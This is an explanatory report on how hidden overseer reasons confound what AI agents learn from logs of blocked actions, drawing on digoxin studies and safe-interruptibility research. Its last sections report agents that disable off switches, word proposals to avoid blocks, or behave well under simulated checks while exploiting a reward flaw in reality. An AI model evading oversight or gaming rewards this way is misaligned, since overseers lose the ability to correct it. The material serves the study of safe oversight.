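# Where the analogy between clinical confounding and learning from overseers breaks down

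## How hidden reasons for intervening distort the record

Confounding by indication is a bias in studies of medical treatment that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors tend to give a drug to the patients they judge to be sickest, and sicker patients do worse whatever they take. A researcher who only compares treated with untreated patients therefore ends up blaming the drug for harm caused by the illness. The same bias can arise outside medicine whenever one party acts on information that bears on the outcome and another later studies the results without that information.

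An AI agent that learns from a log of its supervised work can end up in roughly the same position as the researcher. Suppose an agent manages files for a company while an overseer, which may be a person or a system, watches it and sometimes intervenes by blocking or replacing its actions. Some of the overseer's reasons for intervening may rest on hidden information, meaning facts that the overseer uses, that affect the outcome, and that the agent does not observe. Interventions cluster in the dangerous cases, so bad outcomes cluster around interventions, and the agent may conclude from the log that interventions cause harm.

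Epidemiologists have many remedies for clinical confounding. Whether these also work for learning from overseers depends on how similar the two situations are.

### Digoxin

Researchers have studied the heart drug digoxin both by observing who takes it and by assigning it at random. Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, reviewed 52 studies covering 621,845 patients and pooled the results by type of study. They measured the risk ratio for death, which is the risk among patients on digoxin divided by the risk among patients not on it. In raw observational comparisons the ratio was 1.76. In studies that adjusted statistically for recorded differences between the groups, it was 1.61. In studies that matched patients on propensity, the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded facts of the case, it was 1.18. In randomised trials it was 0.99, with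 a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.05, so digoxin had no visible effect on death.

Ziff and colleagues' explanation is that clinicians learn to use digoxin in sicker patients. In the studies they pooled, patients on the drug were on average about 2.4 years older and had weaker hearts. They also had roughly three times the odds of taking diuretics, a marker of more severe heart failure.

The drop from 1.76 to 0.99 probably overstates the bias, though, because part of it comes from comparing different kinds of patient. All seven randomised trials enrolled heart failure patients, while the observational studies were more mixed. In the observational studies confined to heart failure or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), the raw ratio was 1.33. The observational results also vary a good deal. For the most common form of heart failure in this literature, in which the heart pumps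 weakly, *Association is not causation* lists ten estimates from nine non-randomised studies: five showed digoxin to be harmful, four neutral and one beneficial.

A cleaner comparison comes from inside a single trial. The DIG trial of 1997 assigned 6,800 heart failure patients to digoxin or placebo. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.8% of patients died on digoxin against 35.1% on placebo, and that 26.8% against 34.7% went into hospital with worsening heart failure. Before the trial began, 44% of the participants had already been taking digoxin on their own doctors' judgement. *Residual confounding in observational studies* (Boorsma, Rienstra and colleagues, 2019) describes a later comparison of these earlier users with everyone else in the trial, which was in effect an observational study of the same patients. Earlier users died more often and went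 into hospital more often, and both differences remained after correction for 29 baseline characteristics, so the observational comparison got the direction of digoxin's effect on hospital admissions wrong.

The excess also appeared whether the trial then gave these patients digoxin or placebo. A drug that patients had stopped taking is unlikely to have caused it, unless the drug did lasting damage. Much more likely, the old prescription was a sign that a doctor had thought the patient was doing badly.

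Boorsma and colleagues say 29 corrections did not suffice because physicians add drugs as a patient deteriorates, which selects sicker patients in a way that statistical analysis cannot correct for. A reporting guideline for drug research, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, says more specifically that the choice of treatment depends on the prognosis an individual health professional expects for an individual patient. The chart may record the patient's blood pressure and kidney function, but not the doctor's impression that the patient looks worse than last month.

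Saad and colleagues count the observational studies among the reasons for the decline in digoxin use, along with newer drugs and more cautious guidelines. Their review also reports a pooled analysis of DIG and two recent trials, with 9,013 patients in all. In that analysis, digoxin and its close relative digitoxin cut the combined risk of cardiovascular death or worsening heart failure by 15% but had no significant effect on overall deaths.

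Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* notes that the bias can raise or lower a treatment's apparent risk. In its example, chronically ill people are less likely to get the influenza vaccine, so the vaccinated group starts out healthier and the vaccine can look better than it is. The direction of the bias depends on what the decision-maker responds to. An overseer who stepped in mainly on easy cases would leave a record that made its interventions look more effective than they were.

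### From the doctor to the overseer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning a policy. In online learning, the agent tries policies in the real environment and observes the results. In off-policy learning, as the paper uses the term, the agent learns from existing data produced by another agent or policy, much as an epidemiologist works from charts that doctors filled in.

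Learning from someone else's data goes wrong when that person saw more than the learner does. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which a system learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings contain the speeds and positions of other cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver was also watching. The tail light affected both what the driver did and how likely an accident was.

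They also give a small numerical example. A footballer shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and he scores if the goalkeeper is unfit, which is true half the time. A coach who knows where the player stands but not whether he is healthy sees that half of all close-range shots go in. If the coach then orders every player close to the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots go in, because half the players are unhealthy and an unhealthy player never scores. The coach's observation was accurate, but only for shots that healthy players had chosen to take.

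With an overseer, the decision has two stages. The agent proposes an action, then the overseer lets it through or intervenes. The executed action depends on both the agent's reasons for its proposal and the overseer's reasons for intervening, but the agent may know only its own. Extending the argument from a demonstrator, such as the driver, to an overseer is this report's own step, and the numerical example below is meant to check that it holds.

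### Some vocabulary

The standard definition of a causal effect uses potential outcomes. Each folder the agent wants to delete has two, one if the deletion goes through and one if the overseer blocks it. The effect of blocking is the difference between them. Only one of the two ever occurs, so, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains, the effect in an individual case generally can't be observed. With the right assumptions, researchers can still estimate the average effect over many cases.

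The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do() notation separates seeing from acting. P(harm | blocked) is the share of harmful outcomes among the cases the overseer blocked. P(harm | do(blocked)) is the share there would be if something from outside forced a block in every case, whatever the overseer thought. Schulte and Poupart illustrate the difference with visits to the doctor. Illness is common among people who visit a doctor, but making a person go does not make that person ill. Formally, do() cuts every influence on the variable it sets and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Pearl calls this an "intervention", but from here on that word refers only to what an overseer does.

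A researcher can derive the do() shares from the recorded shares if three assumptions hold. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, an ideal randomised experiment satisfies all three implicitly.

- Exchangeability: given the recorded facts, cases with and without an intervention are otherwise comparable. Hidden information breaks this one directly.
- Positivity: every kind of case sometimes receives an intervention and sometimes does not. If the overseer blocked every single in-use folder, no record could contain what happens when the agent deletes one.
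- Consistency: the outcome in the record is the outcome that belongs to the treatment in the record. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* adds that in practice this calls for a well-defined treatment. A log that enters "delete" for a folder which the overseer in fact archived would violate consistency, and so would one that used "blocked" for several quite different responses.

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* observes that positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that a researcher can check directly against data. But that check covers only the kinds of case that the record distinguishes. If nobody recorded which folders were in use, an agent cannot look up whether the overseer ever let an in-use folder through.

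### One thousand deletions

In this invented example, with invented figures, an agent tidying a company's storage proposes to delete 1,000 folders. Of these, 200 are still in use, but only the overseer can see which ones. The overseer blocks deletion of 180 of the in-use folders and 80 of the 800 unused ones, and archives every blocked folder instead. Harm means somebody loses work they needed. For an in-use folder, the chance of harm is 80% after deletion and 40% after archiving. For an unused folder, it is 5% after deletion and 2.5% after archiving.

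| Folder | Overseer's decision | Executed action | Cases | Chance of harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | Blocks | Archive | 180 | 40% | 72 |
| In use | Lets through | Delete | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Unused | Blocks | Archive | 80 | 2.5% | 2 |
| Unused | Lets through | Delete | 720 | 5% | 36 |

Archiving halves the chance of harm for both kinds of folder, so on these figures an intervention always helps. But the agent's record lacks the first column, so the four rows merge into two groups: 260 blocked proposals with 74 harms, and 740 that went through with 52 harms.

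| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the agent's record | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| Harm if all 1,000 cases went this way | 10% | 20% |

In the record, harm is about four times as common after an intervention as without one. Yet the 1,000 proposals would lead to 80 + 20 = 100 harms if the overseer blocked all of them, and 160 + 40 = 200 if it blocked none.

Both rows of the second table use the same chances of harm. They differ in how much weight each kind of folder gets. For blocking:

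P(harm | do(blocked)) = 0.40 × 200/1,000 + 0.025 × 800/1,000 = 0.10

P(harm | blocked) = 0.40 × 180/260 + 0.025 × 80/260 = 0.285

In-use folders make up 20% of all proposals but 69% of the blocked ones, and under 3% of those that went through. If the overseer had let the 260 blocked folders through, they would have produced 148 harms, a rate of 56.9%. Blocking cut that rate by 28.5 percentage points. But without blocking, it would have been 49.9 points higher than the rate for the other 740 folders, so the agent's record still shows a harm rate 21.4 points higher for blocked folders than for the others.

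The error about deletion is at least as worrying as the error about blocking. The unsupervised effect is what follows from an action that is always carried out as proposed. For deleting a folder, it is a 20% risk of harm, so an agent that took the risk to be 7.0% would underestimate it by a factor of nearly three. The effect under oversight is what follows from proposing an action while the overseer keeps intervening as now. Here it is 126 harms in 1,000 proposals, or 12.6%, so 7.0% is too low for this effect as well.

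A better overseer makes the distortion worse. If the overseer still blocks 260 folders but catches all 200 in-use ones, plus 60 unused ones, the recorded harm rate rises to 31.3% after blocking and falls to 5.0% without it. Positivity also fails, since no in-use folder goes through. An overseer who blocked 260 folders by lottery would protect people much less well, but the record would show the correct harm rates, 10% after blocking and 20% without it, apart from chance variation.

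Collecting more of the same data does not help either. A million proposals handled in the same way would only give more precise estimates of the same 28.5% and 7.0%. The record would also be exactly the same if all folders were alike and archiving really were dangerous, say because the archiving tool corrupts files. The agent's naive conclusion would then be correct. The agent cannot distinguish these two cases using only the log's two columns, so it needs further information or a further assumption.

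### The same table as a clinic

The numbers in the table could describe patients instead of folders. A clinic sees 200 severe cases and 800 mild ones. The doctor can tell them apart, but the chart doesn't record the difference. The doctor gives a drug to 180 of the severe patients and 80 of the mild ones, and it halves the risk of death in both groups. A researcher who sees only prescriptions and deaths finds that 28.5% of treated patients died, compared with 7.0% of untreated patients, and advises against a drug that would halve deaths if everyone took it. This is a more extreme version of what happened with hospital admissions in the DIG data.

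The analogy holds for the core of the problem. In both settings, something hidden from the record influences both the decision to intervene and the outcome, whether it is the doctor's unrecorded impression or the overseer's view of who is using a folder. The resulting error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect, and it grows with the skill of the person deciding.

The agent both generates the cases and learns from them, which has no counterpart in the clinic. A clinical researcher reads charts about patients who were ill anyway, while the 1,000 folders are in the table because the agent proposed to delete them. Three differences follow, and each could be a reason to think that the epidemiologist's problem or remedies do not transfer.

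Schulte and Poupart describe the dataset in offline learning (learning purely from stored data) as collected once and not altered during training, and an archive of medical charts is close to that. But an agent that learns on the job adds to its log as it goes, and what it adds depends on what it has learned so far. If it stops proposing to delete recently opened folders, the overseer faces a different mix of cases, and last month's 28.5% reflects the old mix.

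An agent can try an action and see what happens, whereas a researcher with old charts cannot go back and change a prescription. Schulte and Poupart argue on this basis that an agent learning from its own experience knows the causes of its own actions, so no unobserved factor can influence both its exploratory actions and its rewards. If that also holds under an overseer, much of the trouble in the table should disappear once the agent learns from its own trials.

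The agent also optimises a reward. In Schulte and Poupart's comparison of the two fields, the outcome in a causal model is a variable to predict, while in reinforcement learning it is a reward to maximise. A mistaken estimate of digoxin's effect changes nothing until a doctor or guideline committee acts on it. An agent's estimate directly affects what it does next, and the agent may learn to anticipate or influence the overseer. An agent trained on the deletion record as it stands would have an apparent reason to word its proposals so that fewer are blocked.

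## What an agent can learn by experimenting on its own actions

Schulte and Poupart's proof of their claim about online learning is convincing for an agent that acts alone, but one step fails if an overseer can replace the agent's action. The agent can still get a sound answer from its experiments, but to a narrower question than it probably wanted to ask.

### Why an agent's own trials are normally unconfounded

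The argument starts from a condition that Schulte and Poupart call observation-equivalence, which holds when the policy that generated the data and the policy the agent is learning take the same observations as input. Online learning meets this condition because the same agent generates the data and learns from it. The condition still holds if the agent sometimes explores, say by picking an arbitrary action one time in ten and the action it currently rates best otherwise, since both kinds of choice draw on the same observations.

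If the observations are the same, the learner has seen every cause of the recorded actions that could also affect the outcome, though it may not have seen everything else that affects the outcome. In the football example, the player can't see the goalkeeper's fitness, but this doesn't bias his estimate because it has no influence on whether he shoots. His own health influences his decision, and he knows about it. When he is healthy and close to the goal, half the shots he chooses to take go in, and half would also go in if he were ordered to shoot. Only the coach, who can't see the player's health, would find different scoring rates for chosen and ordered shots.

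For an action a and its observed causes x, it follows that

P(reward | x, a) = P(reward | x, do(a))

An action and a later reward can be correlated because the action affects the reward, because the reward affects the action, or because something else affects both. Time order rules out the second possibility, and holding x fixed rules out the third. So the frequencies in the agent's log measure the action's causal effect on the reward, and the agent doesn't need a causal model to estimate it.

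In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) express the same condition as independence between the agent's action and the hidden state of the world, given everything the agent has observed so far. They illustrate it with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person who tries both buttons will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%, which is correct for anyone who can't tell the colours apart. Someone who only watches another person press buttons, without knowing whether that person sees the colour, cannot work out either percentage.

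People don't always know why they act. Schulte and Poupart discuss a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. They reply that a computer program's interface fixes its possible inputs, and so the causes of its outputs. That seems right, provided the learner keeps those inputs. If the agent picks folders partly by the date somebody last opened them, and the training log drops the dates, then the agent's choices have a cause that the learner can't see. Choosing by coin flip protects against this, because a coin flip shares no cause with the outcome, whatever the log leaves out.

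### Where an override breaks the argument

The point about interfaces applies only to the program's output, which is the proposed action when there is an overseer. The executed action also depends on the overseer's knowledge of who is using a folder, which never passes through the program's interface.

Applying the condition to an overseer is a step beyond the paper, but the result is fairly clear. Treat the agent and the overseer together as the policy that generated the executed actions. That joint policy takes folder use as an input, and the policy the agent is learning does not. Observation-equivalence therefore fails for executed actions, even though the agent is learning online by any ordinary definition. For proposals it holds as before. With x for what the agent observed:

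P(harm | x, proposed action) = P(harm | x, do(proposed action))

P(harm | x, executed action) ≠ P(harm | x, do(executed action)), in general

The published version of *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) has wording that fits this case better: frequencies may mislead "when the behavioral policy is not executable by the learning agent". An agent can't execute the policy "delete unless somebody is using the folder" if it can't tell who is using the folder.

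### Counting the same deletions in different ways

Suppose the agent in the deletion example handles 2,000 folders with the same mix of in-use and unused ones, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to propose deleting or archiving it. The overseer responds to deletion proposals as before and approves every archiving proposal. These figures are again invented, and the calculations are not taken from any source. If the coin flips split the folders evenly, the 1,000 deletion proposals lead to 740 deletions with 52 harms and 260 archivings with 74 harms. The 1,000 archiving proposals lead to 1,000 archivings with 100 harms.

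Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients don't take their assigned treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by assigned treatment, whether or not they took it. An as-treated analysis compares them by the treatment they took. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed their assignment. For the agent, the proposal corresponds to the assigned treatment, and the executed action to the treatment taken.

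| How the agent counts | Harm from deleting | Harm from archiving | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By proposal (intention-to-treat) | 126 of 1,000 = 12.6% | 100 of 1,000 = 10.0% | Archiving |
| By executed action (as-treated) | 52 of 740 = 7.0% | 174 of 1,260 = 13.8% | Deleting |
| Unchanged proposals only (per-protocol) | 52 of 740 = 7.0% | 100 of 1,000 = 10.0% | Deleting |
| True rates with no overseer (unsupervised effect) | 20.0% | 10.0% | Archiving |

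An agent that learns from executed actions prefers deletion, which is the wrong choice with this overseer and would be a worse one without it. Choosing actions by coin flip doesn't prevent this mistake, because the overseer blocks deletion of most in-use folders, so the folders that do get deleted are no longer a random sample. Discarding the blocked cases corrects the figure for archiving but leaves the figure for deletion at 7.0%.

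The mistake also grows as the agent acts on it. As the agent comes to favour deletion, fewer of its archived folders come from its own proposals and more come from blocks, which mostly involve folders in use. Archiving is equally safe throughout, but it appears to cause harm 13.8% of the time when proposals are evenly split, 22.9% when 90% of them are deletions, and 27.8% when 99% are.

Counting by proposal gives the right order and a correct estimate of the effect under oversight. But the 12.6% harm rate depends on this particular overseer as well as on deletion. The same proposals would lead to harm 17.4% of the time if the overseer blocked 260 folders at random, and 11.9% of the time if the overseer blocked all 200 in-use folders and 60 unused ones.

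A different overseer can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the overseer kept each blocked folder where it was, at no risk to anybody, instead of archiving it. Proposing deletion would then lead to harm in 5.2% of cases, against 10% for archiving. The experiment would correctly favour proposing deletion, and the agent would do well to follow that result while the overseer stayed. If the overseer left and the agent kept proposing deletion, it would cause twice as much harm as it would by archiving.

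### Compliance-aware bandits

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) formally treats this choice between proposals and executed actions. A bandit problem is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and observes the reward for that action only. The paper studies a version in which the action the algorithm chose may differ from the action that takes place. Hidden features of the case can influence both the switch and the reward, and the algorithm observes the switch only after choosing. The main example is a patient who may ignore a health app's recommendation. The paper also mentions two cases that resemble oversight, doctors who receive treatment recommendations from an algorithm but may have information the algorithm lacks, and sales teams whose hand-written rules override an advertising algorithm.

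They compare three learning rules. Chosen credits each reward to the action the algorithm chose, Actual credits it to the action that took place, and Comply learns only from rounds in which the two agree. These match the first three rows of the table above.

Success is usually measured by regret, the gap between the reward an algorithm collects and what the best single action would have collected. A good algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under Chosen, every standard guarantee of this kind still holds, because an algorithm that ignores the switches is solving an ordinary bandit problem. Actual and Comply have no such guarantee, and their regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

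In one of Della Penna and colleagues' simulations, half the patients are rich and always take a treatment, and half are poor and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75% for the rich and from 50% to 25% for the poor. If the algorithm recommends it half the time, these figures imply that 58% of treated patients do well, compared with 50% of untreated patients. Actual compares patients by the treatment they took, so it favours the harmful treatment. Chosen compares them by what the algorithm recommended, and the same figures imply that 50% do well when it recommends the treatment and 62.5% when it doesn't. Over 10,000 simulated patients, Actual and Comply performed much worse than Chosen.

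Learning from executed actions can work better, though. If the hidden features don't affect the reward, Actual learns faster than Chosen, which dilutes the difference between treatments by including people who ignore the advice. Actual also did best when Della Penna and colleagues ran simulations on data from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin. They still advise against using it alone because it lacks a guarantee, and offer two hybrids that draw on all three rules while keeping Chosen's guarantee. The hybrids produced 9.2 and 8.9 more survivals per 10,000 patients than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. This advantage is suggestive at most, because the confidence intervals overlap and the simulations relied on assumptions about what non-compliant patients took, which the data did not fully record.

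A good overseer is close to the worst case for Actual, because it decides what to block based on exactly the facts that bear on the outcome. The guarantees for Chosen and the hybrids concern the reward collected while people keep complying as they do now, which is again the effect under oversight.

### Safe interruptibility

Sometimes designers do not want an agent to learn what effect its actions have under oversight. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for going out to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot now gets the reward for only half its trips outside, an average of 0.5 per trip, so it has a reason to stay in and sort, although its designers care more about the boxes outside. The robot has learned the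 shutdowns as part of the task, though the designers meant them to be external to it.

Orseau and Armstrong respond by modelling an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Their scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(h) gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt after history h, where h is the agent's past actions and observations.
- The interruption policy π_INT determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff.
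- The interruption probability θ_t limits how often an interruption takes effect at step t. It begins below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the chance that it takes action a is then

θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

A policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 lets the agent learn, in the limit, to act as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. In other words, the agent should learn what its actions would do without an overseer, even while an overseer is interrupting it.

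Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has this property. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because of that maximum, the update assumes that the agent will make its best choice next, even if an interruption is about to force a different one. (Sarsa, a close relative, uses the next action the agent really takes and lacks the property.) Interruptions change how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, but not what it learns from a visit. With unlimited visits to every combination, the estimates converge on the uninterrupted optimum. Orseau and Armstrong secure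 those visits by letting θ_t rise slowly, for instance as 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

In this scheme, Q-learning credits rewards to the executed actions, as an as-treated analysis does. But in the deletion example, the as-treated analysis gave an effect of 7.0%, while the unsupervised effect was 20%. The theorem and the example can both be right only if the theorem's assumptions exclude the example.

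### What the theorems assume about hidden information

Orseau and Armstrong prove the Q-learning result for a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the current state, and the initiation function depends only on that state, so the agent can see whatever prompts an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong note that the function could also depend on the past without breaking the Markov assumption, but that past is the agent's own history.

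If folder use were part of the state in the deletion example, a Q-learner would learn separate, accurate estimates for in-use and unused folders. When folder use is hidden, its estimate for deletion depends on θ. Deletion appears to be harmful 20% of the time when θ is 0, 14.5% when θ is 0.5, and 7.0% as θ approaches 1. The definition of safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, so the agent's estimate approaches 7.0%, the most misleading of these values.

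The robot could make the same mistake. If rain spoiled the boxes and the robot couldn't sense it, every trip it completed would be in dry weather, and it would overestimate the value of going out.

On one reading, the theorem still holds with hidden information. If the overseer signals before the agent acts, the signal can be part of the state, and θ then makes it random whether the agent obeys. The agent would sometimes delete a flagged folder, find out how dangerous flagged folders are, and learn correct averages for flagged and unflagged ones. But this requires an advance signal that the agent randomly fails to obey. In the deletion example, the overseer blocks the action after the agent proposes it, and the block always takes effect.

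Orseau and Armstrong prove a second theorem for a much larger class of environments, in which the agent sees only its own history and not the full state. They modify an idealised agent so that it is safely interruptible, in a slightly weaker sense, in every deterministic computable environment. These environments can have hidden states, but the history and the next action determine what happens next. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the overseer sees a chance event that no history would reveal, such as a colleague opening a folder this morning.

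In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume that the environment is fully observable. Their definition is designed for several agents learning together, and it restricts individual updates instead of requiring eventual optimality. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and, given the current estimates, state and action, the result of the next update must not depend on θ.

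"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" calls a learning rule neutral if its formula does not use θ, which sets the probability of interruption, and if each experience is independent of θ given the state, the actions of all agents and the current estimates. The paper classes Q-learning as neutral because interruptions affect only which action is taken, and the reward and next state do not depend on interruptions once the state and action are given.

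Hidden information violates this assumption. A lemma in the same paper restates the assumption in a form that is easy to check, which is that once the state and action are known, the outcome carries no information about whether an interruption occurred. In the even split of proposals above, 1,260 folders end up in the archive, 20.6% of them because of a block. Among the 174 archived folders where somebody lost work, 42.5% were archived because of a block, so the outcome carries a good deal of information about the overseer's decision. The discrepancy disappears when folder use is part of the state. Blocks then account for 47.4% of archived in-use folders and 47.4% of the harms among them, and for 9.1% of both among unused folders.

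El Mhamdi and colleagues use the lemma to justify pruning, which means deleting interrupted steps from the log before learning. They recognize that if interruptions happened only on the way to one state, an agent learning from the pruned log would conclude that it could never reach that state. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias. The lemma rules this out only where the agent observes everything relevant. In the deletion example, pruning corresponds to the per-protocol row of the table.

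The same paper gives a small example of a hidden cause. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match, while interruptions push the first towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it explores and no interruption takes effect. If ε is the chance of exploring and θ is the chance that an interruption takes effect, the first agent's choice of 0 earns a reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). An agent that can't see its partner's choices will treat this probability as a property of the game. The hidden cause here is another agent's action rather than an overseer's reasons, but in both cases something the agent can't see connects interruptions to rewards.

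### What experiments on proposals leave open

If the agent also records which action took place, it can learn more from its coin flips than how the proposals rank. This calculation requires that who archives a folder doesn't affect whether harm results. Because the coin flips make the two groups of 1,000 folders alike, about 260 of the folders the agent proposed to archive should be ones the overseer would have blocked it from deleting. Those 260 should account for about 74 of the group's 100 harms. The other 740 account for the remaining 26, a rate of 3.5%, compared with 7.0% for the matching 740 folders that the agent did delete. Deletion therefore doubles the risk among folders the overseer would let the agent delete. The agent can discover this without learning which folders are in use.

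It can't discover what deletion would do to the other 260. In the example the answer is 56.9%, but the overseer stops every one of those deletions. The unsupervised effect is a weighted average of the two groups:

P(harm | do(delete)) = 0.74 × 7.0% + 0.26 × (harm from deleting the folders the overseer blocks)

The missing number is for the folders the overseer thought most dangerous, so the agent has little reason to assume that number is close to the 7.0% it can measure. To estimate the missing number, the agent needs something from outside its own experiments, such as information about the overseer's reasons or some variation in what the overseer blocks.

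## How agents learn to avoid, seek or influence interventions

Patients and doctors respond to incentives, much as an agent adapts to its overseer. A patient who wants stronger painkillers may exaggerate the pain. Many patients skip doses and tell the doctor they took them. A hospital that earns more for treating severe cases has a reason to record the more serious diagnosis when the rules allow it. Such behavior affects medical records, and epidemiologists have to allow for it.

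An agent's training optimises its policy on the same log that the agent or its designers use to estimate the effects of interventions. If training comes to favour wordings that draw fewer blocks, the next batch of data will consist of proposals worded that way. In the clinical case, a patient who exaggerates to get a prescription is not influenced by the death rates a researcher later calculates. Billing is the closest clinical parallel, because a hospital can see which codes brought in more money and adjust. But a hospital adjusts to payments over months or years, while an agent can adjust over millions of trials to the quantity its designers are measuring.

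But with some learning rules, an agent keeps proposing the same action no matter how often the overseer blocks it.

### Why the learning rule matters

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one element to the Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Adding P_A to a Markov decision process gives a modified-action Markov decision process. If nobody overrides the agent, P_A is π(a | s). With an overseer, P_A can be almost anything, and it can depend on the whole policy as well as on what the policy would do in state s. For instance, an overseer might examine the agent's neural network or test the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

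An agent that loses reward when others modify its actions can reduce the loss in two ways. It can steer towards situations where modifications constrain it less, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. It can also adjust its policy to trigger fewer modifications in its current situation, for example by looking harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt call the first tendency an adversarial state incentive and the second an adversarial policy incentive.

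Which of these incentives an agent has depends on what its learning rule optimises. The common rules all aim at the same best policy when the agent's actions go through unchanged, but with modifications they come apart:

- Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and move towards those that collect the most reward. Only the total counts, so the agent may learn to avoid modifications in either way.
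- Q-learning credits the executed action and assumes that the agent will make its best choice next. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges on the best policy for a world without modifications, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result on safe interruptibility to overseers who respond to the whole policy.
- Sarsa looks at the agent's next action instead of its best one, which is ambiguous if the policy picks one action and a different one takes place. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy picks and converges on the same policy as Q-learning.
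- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place. It allows for modifications at later steps but not at the current one, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had suggested instead that an algorithm's behavior depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. But Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy and still behaves like Q-learning, so this distinction can't fully explain how the algorithms behave.

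### Simulated oversight and the off switch

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either place. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

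Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column below is a separate, undiscounted calculation based on the stated rewards.

| Learning rule | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
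| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| None (honest policy, for comparison) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

With Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, the agent repeatedly tries to exploit the flaw and the supervisor catches it each time. With empirical Sarsa, the agent learns to expect the abort and goes to the simulation instead, where nobody stops it. Evolution strategies find the highest-reward policy, which is to behave well where the supervisor checks and exploit the flaw where doing so has real consequences. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it no longer has to. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because these agents make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

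The deceptive policy works only because the agent can tell the simulation from reality. If the two looked the same, the agent would have to act the same way in both, and its best option would become completing the task properly, with a value of 1.8.

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Agents trained by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, although some virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies, probably because of unstable training. Agents trained by empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores modifications to its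 actions therefore behaves well in the first world but badly in the second.

A designer can sometimes get both right by choosing which action to log. If the log for the whisky world records the move the agent chose instead of the random move it made, drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. This works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state. It would not work for the supervisor who runs simulations, who responds to what the agent does in other states.

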